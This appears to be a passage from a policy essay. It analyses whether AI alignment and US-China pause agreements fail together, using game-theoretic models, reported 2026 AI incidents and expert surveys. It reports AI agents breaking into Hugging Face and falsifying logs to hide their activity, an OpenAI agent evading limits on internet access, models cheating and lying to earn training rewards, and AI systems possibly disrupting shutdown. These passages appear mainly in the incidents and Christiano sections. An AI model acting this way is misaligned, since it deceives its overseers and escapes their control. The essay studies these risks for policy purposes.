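| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

A 12-month mutual pause leaves a 27% risk, only two percentage points lower than when the leader pauses alone for the same time. Nearly all the benefit of an agreement comes from allowing a longer pause, since a leader acting alone loses its lead after 12 months.

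The long pauses cut risk so sharply in part because they free computing power. If the leader moves its capability research budget into safety, safety's share rises from 5% to 55% and knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast. A twelve-month pause then adds about 2.2 to S and cuts later danger to about 11%.

Pauses remove less risk in the slower takeoff. Of the 10.3% risk that remains after a 36-month pause, 8.9 points come from the follower, whose safety research is slower. If the follower matched the leader's safety research, the total risk would fall to 1.5%.

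All these figures depend on the assumption that the danger ends for both countries as soon as one of them completes the takeoff, for example because the winner intervenes to protect everyone. If the other country's takeoff continues, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause rises from 6.7% to 79%, so the assumption matters almost as much as whether the countries race or pause. Someone who doubts that the winner could make the other country's AI safe has little reason to accept the low figures.

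### Why the agreement gets harder to keep

During a mutual pause, the capability gap stays the same but both countries' computing power keeps growing. A follower that secretly resumed development would therefore catch up faster the later it started. Catching up would take 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two years. The unused computing power would speed up a race if the agreement collapsed (the "dry tinder" problem), and it also weakens the agreement while both sides are still keeping it.

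Gan uses a game to work out when a country gains by cheating on a pause. Each country gets 2.5 if both cooperate and 1.0 if they race openly. If one secretly breaks out and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the breakout in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

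As the time for discovery shrinks, keeping that chance at 32% takes more intensive and expensive monitoring. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. At the price Gan assumes, the cost exceeds that limit once the follower can catch up in less than 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
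|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Takeoff takes 36 months | 19.1 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader's secret advances also get faster, and 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the leader's level of safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
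| Follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

"Supportable" means only that each country would join and comply if it expected the other to do the same, and a race is still possible even if a pause meets this standard. With a 32% chance of discovery, a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three.

### Whether the best pauses would hold

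The 36-month pause cuts risk the most, but in the baseline it stops being supportable after 18.9 months. Matched safety research extends this to 25.5 months, which is still too short. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the pause supportable until month 31.8, when too little time remains before the scheduled restart for a breakout to succeed.

On Gan's figures, a 24-month pause would have no vulnerable period, even though it runs past month 18.9, because Gan calculated that date for a 36-month pause. In a 24-month pause, from about month 17 the follower needs longer to catch up than the pause has left to run. The longest pause without a vulnerable period would be about 26 months (18.9 + 6.9), and matched safety research would extend it to about 31. These totals are rough, because Gan does not work out what a breakout shortly before a scheduled restart would be worth. The game also treats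 each review date separately, whereas governments that expect an agreement to fail in month 19 may start preparing much earlier.

A bigger problem with combining the two sets of results is that their levels of danger differ, even though they share the growth of computing power and the follower's catch-up times. The game assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries cooperate and 40% if both race. The simulation gives 2.3% for a 36-month pause and 80% for a race.

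The difference affects whether a country would really restart after discovering a breakout. Restarting wins back a share of strategic control worth 2 if the country survives. At a 40% risk, that is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, more than the combined 0.8 for development cost and added danger. At an 80% risk, it is worth only 0.4, less than the extra development cost of 0.6. The country would then rather keep waiting, so its threat to restart doesn't deter anyone.

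When Gan reruns the game with the simulation's own risks, cooperation is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, too little safety research has accumulated to make a race survivable, so none of the mutual pauses in the risk table would be supportable from the start. Lowering the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25% makes the threat to restart credible at once, but it also makes cooperation worth so much less that it is supportable only until month 0.1.

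Another mismatch makes the game too pessimistic, because it treats losing the lead during the pause as a decisive defeat. In the simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower advanced would still complete the takeoff first, in month 39.6. A breakout would then be less tempting than it is in the game, unless even a temporary lead was enough to gain control.

The risk figures for mutual pauses also apply only if both countries comply. Suppose a pause that collapses is as dangerous as an immediate race. A 24-month agreement with probability p of holding then leaves a risk of 6.7% × p + 80% × (1 − p). This is below the 29% risk for a leader pausing alone only if p is above about 70%. The threshold would be lower if safety research done before the collapse made the later race safer, and higher if the accumulated computing power made it more dangerous.

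### How a pause and safety research help each other

In the model, a pause and safety research depend on each other. A pause makes safety research more effective because it frees computing power and lets knowledge build up before the most dangerous models exist. At full speed, three-quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months of the takeoff.

Shared safety research in turn makes the pause last longer. Suppose the follower has to match the leader's safety research while both countries comply, and goes back to its own weaker programme if the agreement breaks down. This makes cooperation safer without making cheating or racing safer. In Gan's simulation, matching the leader's research reduces risk by about a third for a 36-month pause. Applied to the game, this lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. The countries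 can then tolerate a catch-up time of 5.44 months instead of 6.89, which extends the pause from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

Because the two routes help each other, difficult alignment can make both fail. If safety research achieves little per month, a pause removes less danger, and sharing the research does less to prolong the pause. In the companion paper, Gan considers a cap on monthly risk of about 1.6% per company, combined with a promise to delay AI by no more than a year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

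The model may overstate how much a pause helps research. It assumes that a month of safety work is equally productive at every level of AI capability. If researchers need more advanced systems, either to study or as assistants, they would learn less from a pause at the start of the takeoff than these figures imply.

### Borrowed inputs

Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says that no evidence guides the game's values for survival and strategic control. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% and 40% risks come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). Its authors say they are highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, and they offer these figures "for the sake of example". The follower's lag and the year it needs to catch up also come from the post.

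Gan's 75% chance of catastrophe comes from Lifland's own organisation. It therefore does not independently confirm Lifland's estimate for AI 2040 of a 25% chance of avoiding a takeover in a race, though the two seem to match. Averaging them would count one group's judgement twice.

The two analyses disagree about capping monthly risk. The AI Futures Project thinks such a cap would be the best domestic rule, because it slows development late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest. In Gan's model, a cap of this kind lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 65% but raises the risk from both countries together from 80% to 97%, because the late slowdown lets a follower that is still racing nearly catch up with the leader when both have very capable AI. Since the two analyses share their main inputs, the difference probably comes from how they treat the follower.

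The finding that catch-up time shrinks depends least on the borrowed numbers. Gan proves that it falls towards zero whenever both countries' capabilities are frozen and the follower's computing power keeps growing. But Gan assumes that growth. An agreement that stopped countries from adding AI chips would remove this cause, though better algorithms could still shorten the time.

### Games without a clock

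Other models cover whether states would want an agreement, but not how long it could last. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes two states that each decide once whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of superintelligence. The result depends on how bad the states think losing control would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.

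The preprint's formulas give two thresholds for equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology. Each state will pause if the other does once the harm from losing control exceeds about 1.6 times the benefit of winning, and will pause whatever the other does once it exceeds about 8.9 times the benefit. Between these values, a moratorium depends on trust. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, polls and new government institutions as evidence that states are coming to expect greater harm from losing control, though they think the room for a moratorium is still limited.

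The game includes no monitoring and no accumulation of safety knowledge. It also assumes that pausing removes all risk, and one of the states still gets superintelligence in the end. A moratorium in this sense already includes success at alignment, so the game can't be used to compare alignment and international coordination.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) does include detection. In its model, an agreement is stable if cooperating is worth more than cheating. The expected value of cheating is the value of winning the race, multiplied by the chance that the race avoids catastrophe and by the cheater's chance of winning. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating and a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as the cheater's chance of winning is below 74%. Faster detection lowers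 the cheater's chance of winning. If growing computing power raised that chance during a pause, as Gan's model suggests, an agreement that was stable when the countries signed it could later become unstable.

In both of these models, more danger makes restraint more attractive, except in Gan's rerun with the higher risks, because a race can be so dangerous that nobody would restart one to punish a cheater.

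## The AI incidents of 2026 and what they did to both sets of odds

In most of the models just described, a state becomes more willing to hold back as AI looks more dangerous. The second half of 2026 offers some evidence on whether real governments and companies behave this way, because a series of incidents gave them new reasons to doubt that AI was under control.

### July to December

In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, they also falsified logs to hide their activity, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. The July attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

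Companies responded before governments did. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), linked to the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and called for slower gains in AI capability, but not a halt to training. Amodei wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. OpenAI's leaders also called for a slower pace. Later that month, OpenAI paused more training after an agent got around its limits on internet access, according to the Press Trust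 of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that President Trump dismissed warnings of an AI threat as a "sick conspiracy". Less than two weeks later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the US and China set up a dialogue on AI risks and agreed to open a channel to report incidents to each other. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named using Trump's preferred term for AI. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

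Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the end of the month, Amodei proposed legislation in a second essay, and Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks.

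None of the agreements between governments limits what anyone may build, so coordination has not yet succeeded. The agreements could still make a limit easier to reach. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel could work, both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. A treaty would need much of the same information. But the September announcement did not specify who would run the channel or what would trigger its use, and the details were still open when the leaders met in Shenzhen, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

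### Fast progress and rivalry

Fast AI progress can cause both alignment and coordination to fail, because it leaves researchers and diplomats less time. On 5 November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of research at Anthropic. According to Liron Shapira's *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027*, METR found progress at about twice the earlier rate, with AI responsible for roughly 80% of it. The AI Futures Project then returned its forecast of an intelligence explosion to 2027. If that forecast is right, two governments that did not agree in two months on how a hotline would work have about a year to agree on much harder questions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought many people had shortened their forecasts too much. In *AI #194*, he told readers to be prepared for things to look mostly normal in 2029 as well.

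Commercial rivalry also continued after the calls for a slower pace. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that by mid-November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models, and Anthropic was selling shares to the public for the first time. The releases are only modest evidence against the companies' sincerity, because the models may have been well into development before September, and Anthropic did postpone its next one.

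Rivalry between states is a better-documented obstacle to an agreement. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing into regulation would mean losing "the race to China". Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that China's government has also rejected calls to slow down, which it regards as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Amodei's proposal for restraint had given China some grounds for suspicion and became part of the dispute. He wanted democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible so that they could slow down without falling behind, and China's Foreign Ministry responded by criticising "narratives of threat".

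For rivalry to be a common cause, it must also make alignment less likely to succeed. Amodei says that commercial pressure can make the risks worse, which is plausible, but the events of 2026 don't show how much safety work a company skipped because a competitor was close behind. Rivalry also can't easily explain changes during the year, since it was already intense before July.

Fast progress helped both routes in some ways. It was the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. He thought AI had begun to build its own successors so quickly that people might lose the ability to understand and control it. This lowered his confidence in alignment but made him more willing to coordinate. Stronger models can also help alignment research. Amodei calls current models a "gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong, whereas those of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone in a sustained way.

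### What the July attack changed

The attack on Hugging Face was Amodei's second reason. He worried that within 6–12 months, a more capable group of agents with a similar degree of misalignment could do catastrophic damage. He also noted that less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic. This is a documented case of a warning shot, in which bad news about alignment made someone with influence more willing to coordinate. The evidence for such an effect is weaker for most other responses.

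| Response | Link to an incident | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Probable | OpenAI announced it while revising its safety rules after the attack |
| Amodei's September proposals | Documented | The essay cites the attack |
| OpenAI's September pause | Documented | OpenAI acted after its agent evaded limits on internet access |
| US–China incident channel | Partly documented | Bessent mentioned uncontrolled agents, but not the July attack specifically |
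| White House accord | Timing only | Its steps resemble Amodei's, but that doesn't show why the government acted |
| US–China understanding on military decisions | Timing only | The two countries had reached a similar one on nuclear weapons in 2024 |
| Anthropic's delay of its next model | Anthropic denies one | Amodei says that no safety incident caused the delay |

Bessent's remark is the closest thing to an official explanation of the channel. According to Arab48's Arabic report *Washington and Beijing open a communication channel for "superintelligence" incidents* (2026), he said before the September summit that the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks such as uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. That shows that officials had such incidents in mind, but not that they would have gone without a channel if the July attack hadn't happened.

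The earlier diplomacy suggests that the two governments might have set up a dialogue even without the attack. China said after a summit in May that they had agreed to hold talks on AI. In June Xi warned of a "loss of control" over the technology. In mid-July, before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the attackers, he returned to the theme in a speech that Mowshowitz reproduced in *AI #177 Part 2*. China was therefore interested in talks before OpenAI's role in the attack was known. The American position did change, since the White House did not confirm any new dialogue in May but announced one in September. The attack may have contributed, but so may both governments' wish to have something to announce at a state visit.

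In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. He also said that AI had some "bad elements" that called for care. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes the speech at length. Four months after the attack, Trump was willing to discuss particular dangers but not to accept an international limit.

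The limited response fits the survival stories paper's view that a ban would need an accident both serious and clearly caused by AI, since neither incident met both conditions. AI agents clearly caused the July attack, but it did little harm. In November, outages caused wider disruption, affecting air traffic control, banking and other networks, but their cause was less clear. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that the outages led people to fear AI-powered cyberattacks. Mowshowitz noted that most of the official explanations denied an attack and blamed AI systems that had overloaded a network, or urgent security fixes that had crashed one.

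A weak agreement may still matter if a clearer warning comes later. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum for diplomacy on AI safety, compares the situation to the protection of the ozone layer. In 1985 governments signed a convention that set no binding limits on harmful chemicals. Seven weeks later scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole, and in 1987 the convention led to the binding Montreal Protocol. The incident channel could be a similar starting point, although replacing a class of chemicals threatened no government's military position.

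American voters are more willing to accept limits on AI than their president. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He gives no comparable figures from before July, so we can't tell from the poll how much of this concern came from the incidents. He also thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the Democrats' large victory in November's congressional elections. But overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House, and the Democrats won 56 and at least 250.

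### When alignment seems to be going well

Apparent progress on alignment can have the opposite effect to a warning shot, by making an agreement seem unnecessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". It is hard to say how much his confidence in alignment contributes to his case against a halt, because he also cites the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states will build it first.

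In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. He adds that Anthropic's strategy depends on this belief, since a company that expected careful work to fail could not justify building the technology. If so, Amodei may hold the belief partly because the strategy requires it.

In a November debate, Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people, and how much it matters that current ones mostly "seem to be pretty nice" (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They still agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be needed, so people who are more optimistic about alignment do not necessarily give up on an agreement.

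The politicians showed little sign of this mechanism. Johnson said he opposed quick regulation because of competition with China, and Trump spoke of AI's benefits and American leadership. Neither claimed that researchers were close to solving alignment.

Better prospects for alignment can also make a slowdown more attractive. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The effect of good news on the case for a slowdown depends on whether it suggests that researchers have nearly finished or that they could finish with more time.

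If apparent progress on alignment leads governments to drop the idea of a treaty, alignment may still succeed while coordination fails, provided the progress is real. If the systems only seem aligned, governments have dropped the treaty for a bad reason and both routes fail. Apparent progress can therefore make correlated failure less or more likely, depending on how reliable the tests of alignment are.

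### Christiano's estimate and its conditions

Paul Christiano, whose 50% estimate from 2019 appeared at the start, gave a new one in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November. He now heads the Alignment Research Center, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the US government's centre for testing AI, but he was speaking for himself. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth as people do now, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

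He did not give a single overall probability. If developers built AI as quickly as they could and in the easiest way, he thought the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped that the actual chance was much lower, since he did not expect them to go quite that fast, but he thought the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses:

```
P(takeover | fastest, easiest development)  ≈ 50%
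P(takeover | realistic policy responses)    = not stated, but "exceptionally high"
```

The difference between the two lines is the risk that realistic policies would remove, which would be 15 percentage points if the second figure were 35% and 30 if it were 20%. Christiano warned that no quantitative model or set of past cases could supply these numbers. Coordination would not account for all of this reduction, because his third lecture covered transparency and shared safety standards as well as international agreements.

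Other people can easily drop the conditions when they repeat the estimate. Wiblin, introducing the lectures, described the risk as perhaps as high as 50% "if we don't take significant additional precautions". That condition is milder than developers taking no precautions, because they already take some. Christiano also gave a one-in-three chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. That is not the chance that AI would overthrow it.

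The new estimate is also close to the one from 2019, but the 2019 estimate assumed only a lack of coordination. A company can spend heavily on safety without coordinating with anyone, so the 2019 condition allows for careful development, which the 2026 condition rules out. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show whether he has become more or less optimistic.

Christiano is pessimistic about the available fixes because of how developers train their models. Training rewards high scores, and the models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the fixes are promising but partial, and that none is reliable yet. Patel reports that Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano puts his own organisation's chance of success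 closer to 10% than 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

He argues for slowing down now because it will be harder later. AI companies don't yet have the security, governance or risk management they would need to stop at the critical moment. He told Patel that they should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while it was still being developed, and the companies would then find it too risky to slow down, even if they saw their systems going wrong. Poor security is therefore a common cause of failure in both coordination and alignment, since the same theft would end the companies' restraint and cut short their alignment work.

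Misaligned AI could also prevent an agreement directly. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano said in his second lecture that shutting AI down would require many people to cooperate, which AI systems could disrupt. If he is right, an early alignment failure in a weak system can frighten people into an agreement, but a later failure in a very capable system may leave them unable to reach or enforce one.

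### Sign and size

The correlation between the routes is a pattern across many possible futures. The events of 2026 come from only one of those futures, in which neither route has yet clearly succeeded or failed. They can show that a mechanism operates, as Amodei's essay does for warning shots, but not how strong it is compared with the other mechanisms.

An invented example shows why their relative strength matters. Suppose alignment has a 30% chance overall and an agreement has a 10% chance. Half of all futures include a warning shot, which lowers the chance of alignment to 25% and raises the chance of an agreement to 15%. In the other half the chances are 35% and 5%. Now suppose instead that half of all futures have fast AI progress, with chances of 10% and 2%, and half have slow progress, with chances of 50% and 18%. If nothing else connects the routes, the correlation in each case is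 the product of the two changes, divided by √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.137:

```
Warning shot:   (0.25 − 0.30) × (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.137  =  −0.02
Fast progress:  (0.10 − 0.30) × (0.02 − 0.10) / 0.137  =  +0.12
```

The warning shot triples the chance of an agreement, yet it offsets only about a sixth of the correlation that fast progress creates. To offset more, it would have to change the odds of both routes much more. The responses to the July attack suggest that an incident that hurts nobody does not change what governments do that much, but we can infer little from them about how governments would respond to an incident that killed thousands.

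The effect of fast progress is harder to judge from these events, because progress was fast throughout the period and there is no slower version of 2026 to compare it with. A positive correlation between the two sets of odds seems more likely than a negative one, but more because of the general argument about lack of time than because of anything that happened between July and December. Forecasters could improve the evidence by recording their odds for both routes before and after each new incident, which would show whether the two usually move together or in opposite directions.

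## Negotiators, researchers and forecasters: who could make the estimate

Few people can judge the odds of both AI alignment and international coordination. Arms control negotiators know how governments reach agreements but seldom study alignment, and most alignment researchers have never negotiated with a foreign government. Forecasters with good track records may know little about either subject. All three groups have answered questions about AI, but the questions were different for each group.

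### A treaty and a deal between leaders

In March 2024, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, physicists who founded Gladstone AI, published the first US government-commissioned assessment of catastrophic AI risk. In autumn 2026 they interviewed leading arms control negotiators and stated the result in the title of their post, *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. When the brothers appeared on the podcast Doom Debates, its host, Shapira, qualified this to say that there will be no treaty if the status quo continues.

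On the podcast, Jeremie Harris objected on procedural grounds, calling a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it by a two-thirds majority. Although the last of the START treaties replaced earlier treaties on the same subject, it took from April 2010 to February 2011 to get from signature to entry into force, according to Lawfare. Those ten months are more than half of the 18-month takeoff in Gan's model.

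The brothers nevertheless expect the two governments to negotiate. They foresee an AI accident that kills many people. Jeremie Harris gave the example of 93 million people losing power for a month and two million dying. Trump would then deal directly with Xi, and would first demand proof that China had stopped. Harris said the technology to prove this doesn't exist yet, so the brothers want the United States to prepare its enforcement tools now.

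In November 2024, the leaders of the United States and China made a small deal of this kind in Peru, agreeing to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons (Los Angeles Times, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The accord didn't go to the Senate. It came only months after talks in Switzerland where the Chinese delegation had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical, so a failed meeting is weak evidence that the next one will fail.

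The usual precedent for a deal after a disaster is the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow had produced nothing of substance before the crisis. Nine months after it, the two countries had signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The treaty needed Senate approval and got it within two months of signature, so a crisis can weaken the procedural obstacle too. But neither agreement reduced anyone's arsenal, and China never went through a comparable crisis. The Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* quotes Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai, who thought in September that concrete joint steps might also need "some accident or crisis".

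An invented example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a deadly AI disaster by 2030. A ratified treaty has a 10% chance after a disaster and 1% without one, and a deal between the two leaders has chances of 50% and 5%:

```
Ratified treaty:        0.20 × 10%  +  0.80 × 1%  =   2.8%
Deal between leaders:   0.20 × 50%  +  0.80 × 5%  =  14.0%
```

A negotiator could hold both views, and a newspaper could accurately report either. If only 30% of the leaders' deals included verification good enough to catch cheating, the chance of a deal that actually restrained both countries would be 4.2%.

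About 70% of the 14% comes from worlds where a disaster has already happened. In those worlds people have learned that AI is hard to control, so the chance of a takeover under the deal may be well above Lifland's 28% for AI 2040, where the two countries agree before any such disaster. Multiplying a negotiator's estimate of the chance of one deal by an alignment researcher's estimate of the chance of safety under a different deal would not give the chance of reaching either deal and being safe under it.

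### How far specialists in diplomacy agree

Other specialists share the negotiators' doubts about formal treaties. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that rebuilding the old nuclear treaty system is unlikely to work with three major nuclear powers instead of two. It also finds that concern about AI has already led to modest progress on nuclear risks outside the usual arms control formats. In the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls a formal agreement perhaps "near impossible" but also unnecessary, because the leaders only need to create political space by acknowledging shared risks. The coordination route requires much more than that.

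They agree much less about China. Authors at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence-policy institute, wrote in July 2026 that China strongly prefers arms control for AI because it intends to cheat while the United States complies. The Council on Foreign Relations describes China as sceptical of arms control. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that China sees any American proposal for limits as a trap. If China wants a treaty in order to cheat, the hard part is verification, but better inspection technology would help less if China regards every offer as a trap, because the hard part would then be getting it to negotiate.

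Specialists can also read the same event in opposite ways. The September summit produced the incident channel, which might be a first step towards a limit. But Prescott (2026) warned in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that the summit might be remembered as a fatal blunder, because the governments and the industry preferred ceremony to action. Scorers could therefore disagree about whether a forecast of "progress on AI at the summit" was correct.

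The Harris brothers' own views matter too, since interviewers choose whom to ask and which answers to stress. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* treats Jeremie Harris as a China hawk whose knowledge of AI has led him to see a case for coordinating with Beijing. Hawks are expected to be pessimistic about a treaty, so his pessimism is weak evidence. His expectation that the two leaders will negotiate is stronger evidence, because it goes against that reputation. It also matters which negotiations the interviewees have in mind, because American experience of nuclear arms control comes mostly from dealing with Moscow and may be a poor guide to Beijing.

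### Field's survey of AI researchers

AI researchers should know more about the technical route, but many have never studied it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About 1,090 people received the survey by email, most of them with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated nine statements about AI risk before and after reading one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

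Field took the statements from objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews. The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool its users can control and switch off, and the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own.

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers, average | Academics, average | Industry, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
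| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Averages run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The safety researchers stand out most on the off switch and on whether people exaggerate the risks, but there were very few of them. Field's percentages for the respondents' jobs fit a total of 86 people, which would include eight safety researchers. The averages for that group are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. Most had taken part in the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

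Such ratings also don't translate into probabilities. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. These views are consistent, because someone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance may think that the warnings are exaggerated and that 5% is alarming.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. One example is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Of the survey's respondents, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The abstract misreports the 21% as the share who had heard of it. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was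 only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The influence could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The texts barely changed anyone's mind, which suggests that a short briefing would not bring a panel to agreement.

None of the nine statements in Field's survey concerns coordination. Field did ask when people should build AGI, with answers from "as fast as possible" to "never", but this records what respondents want. Someone who wants the world never to build AGI may still think an agreement has no chance. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of diplomacy. Their judgement is most useful for the conditional part of the estimate, such as how much an extra five years would improve the odds of alignment, but the survey didn't ask about that either.

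### Five positions behind "alignment by default"

Even on their own subject, researchers' answers depend on how they interpret the question. People often ask whether AI will be aligned "by default", but the phrase can mean at least three things, and there are two ways to reject it. The table shows invented credences for one imaginary researcher.

| What alignment takes | Credence | Does it happen "by default"? |
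|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because sufficient intelligence leads to good goals | 5% | Yes |
| Ordinary market pressure to sell safe products | 10% | Yes, if commercial incentives count |
| Market pressure plus normal staff concern, social norms and the usual government responses | 25% | Yes, if ordinary regulation counts |
| Special effort, such as large research programmes and new laws | 45% | No |
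| Severe limits on AI development, because the problem is otherwise too hard | 15% | No |

This researcher could answer 5%, 15% or 40% without changing their mind about anything. If asked whether alignment is achievable without severe limits on development, they would answer 85%.

The 40% also overlaps with the coordination route. It includes "the usual government responses", so a researcher who thinks governments usually react to disasters may already have counted a deal between Trump and Xi. Adding the benefit of a deal to that 40% would then count it twice. A survey can avoid this by telling respondents which policies to assume, for example that each country keeps its present laws and signs no new agreement on AI.

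### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to forecast questions that are hard to check, has tested risk estimates more than anyone else. The participants in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were 80 experts on particular risks or on existential risk in general and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They forecast first alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams, and they had to write down their reasons.

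The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2% and 12%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups. Neither question covers a takeover that leaves most people alive.

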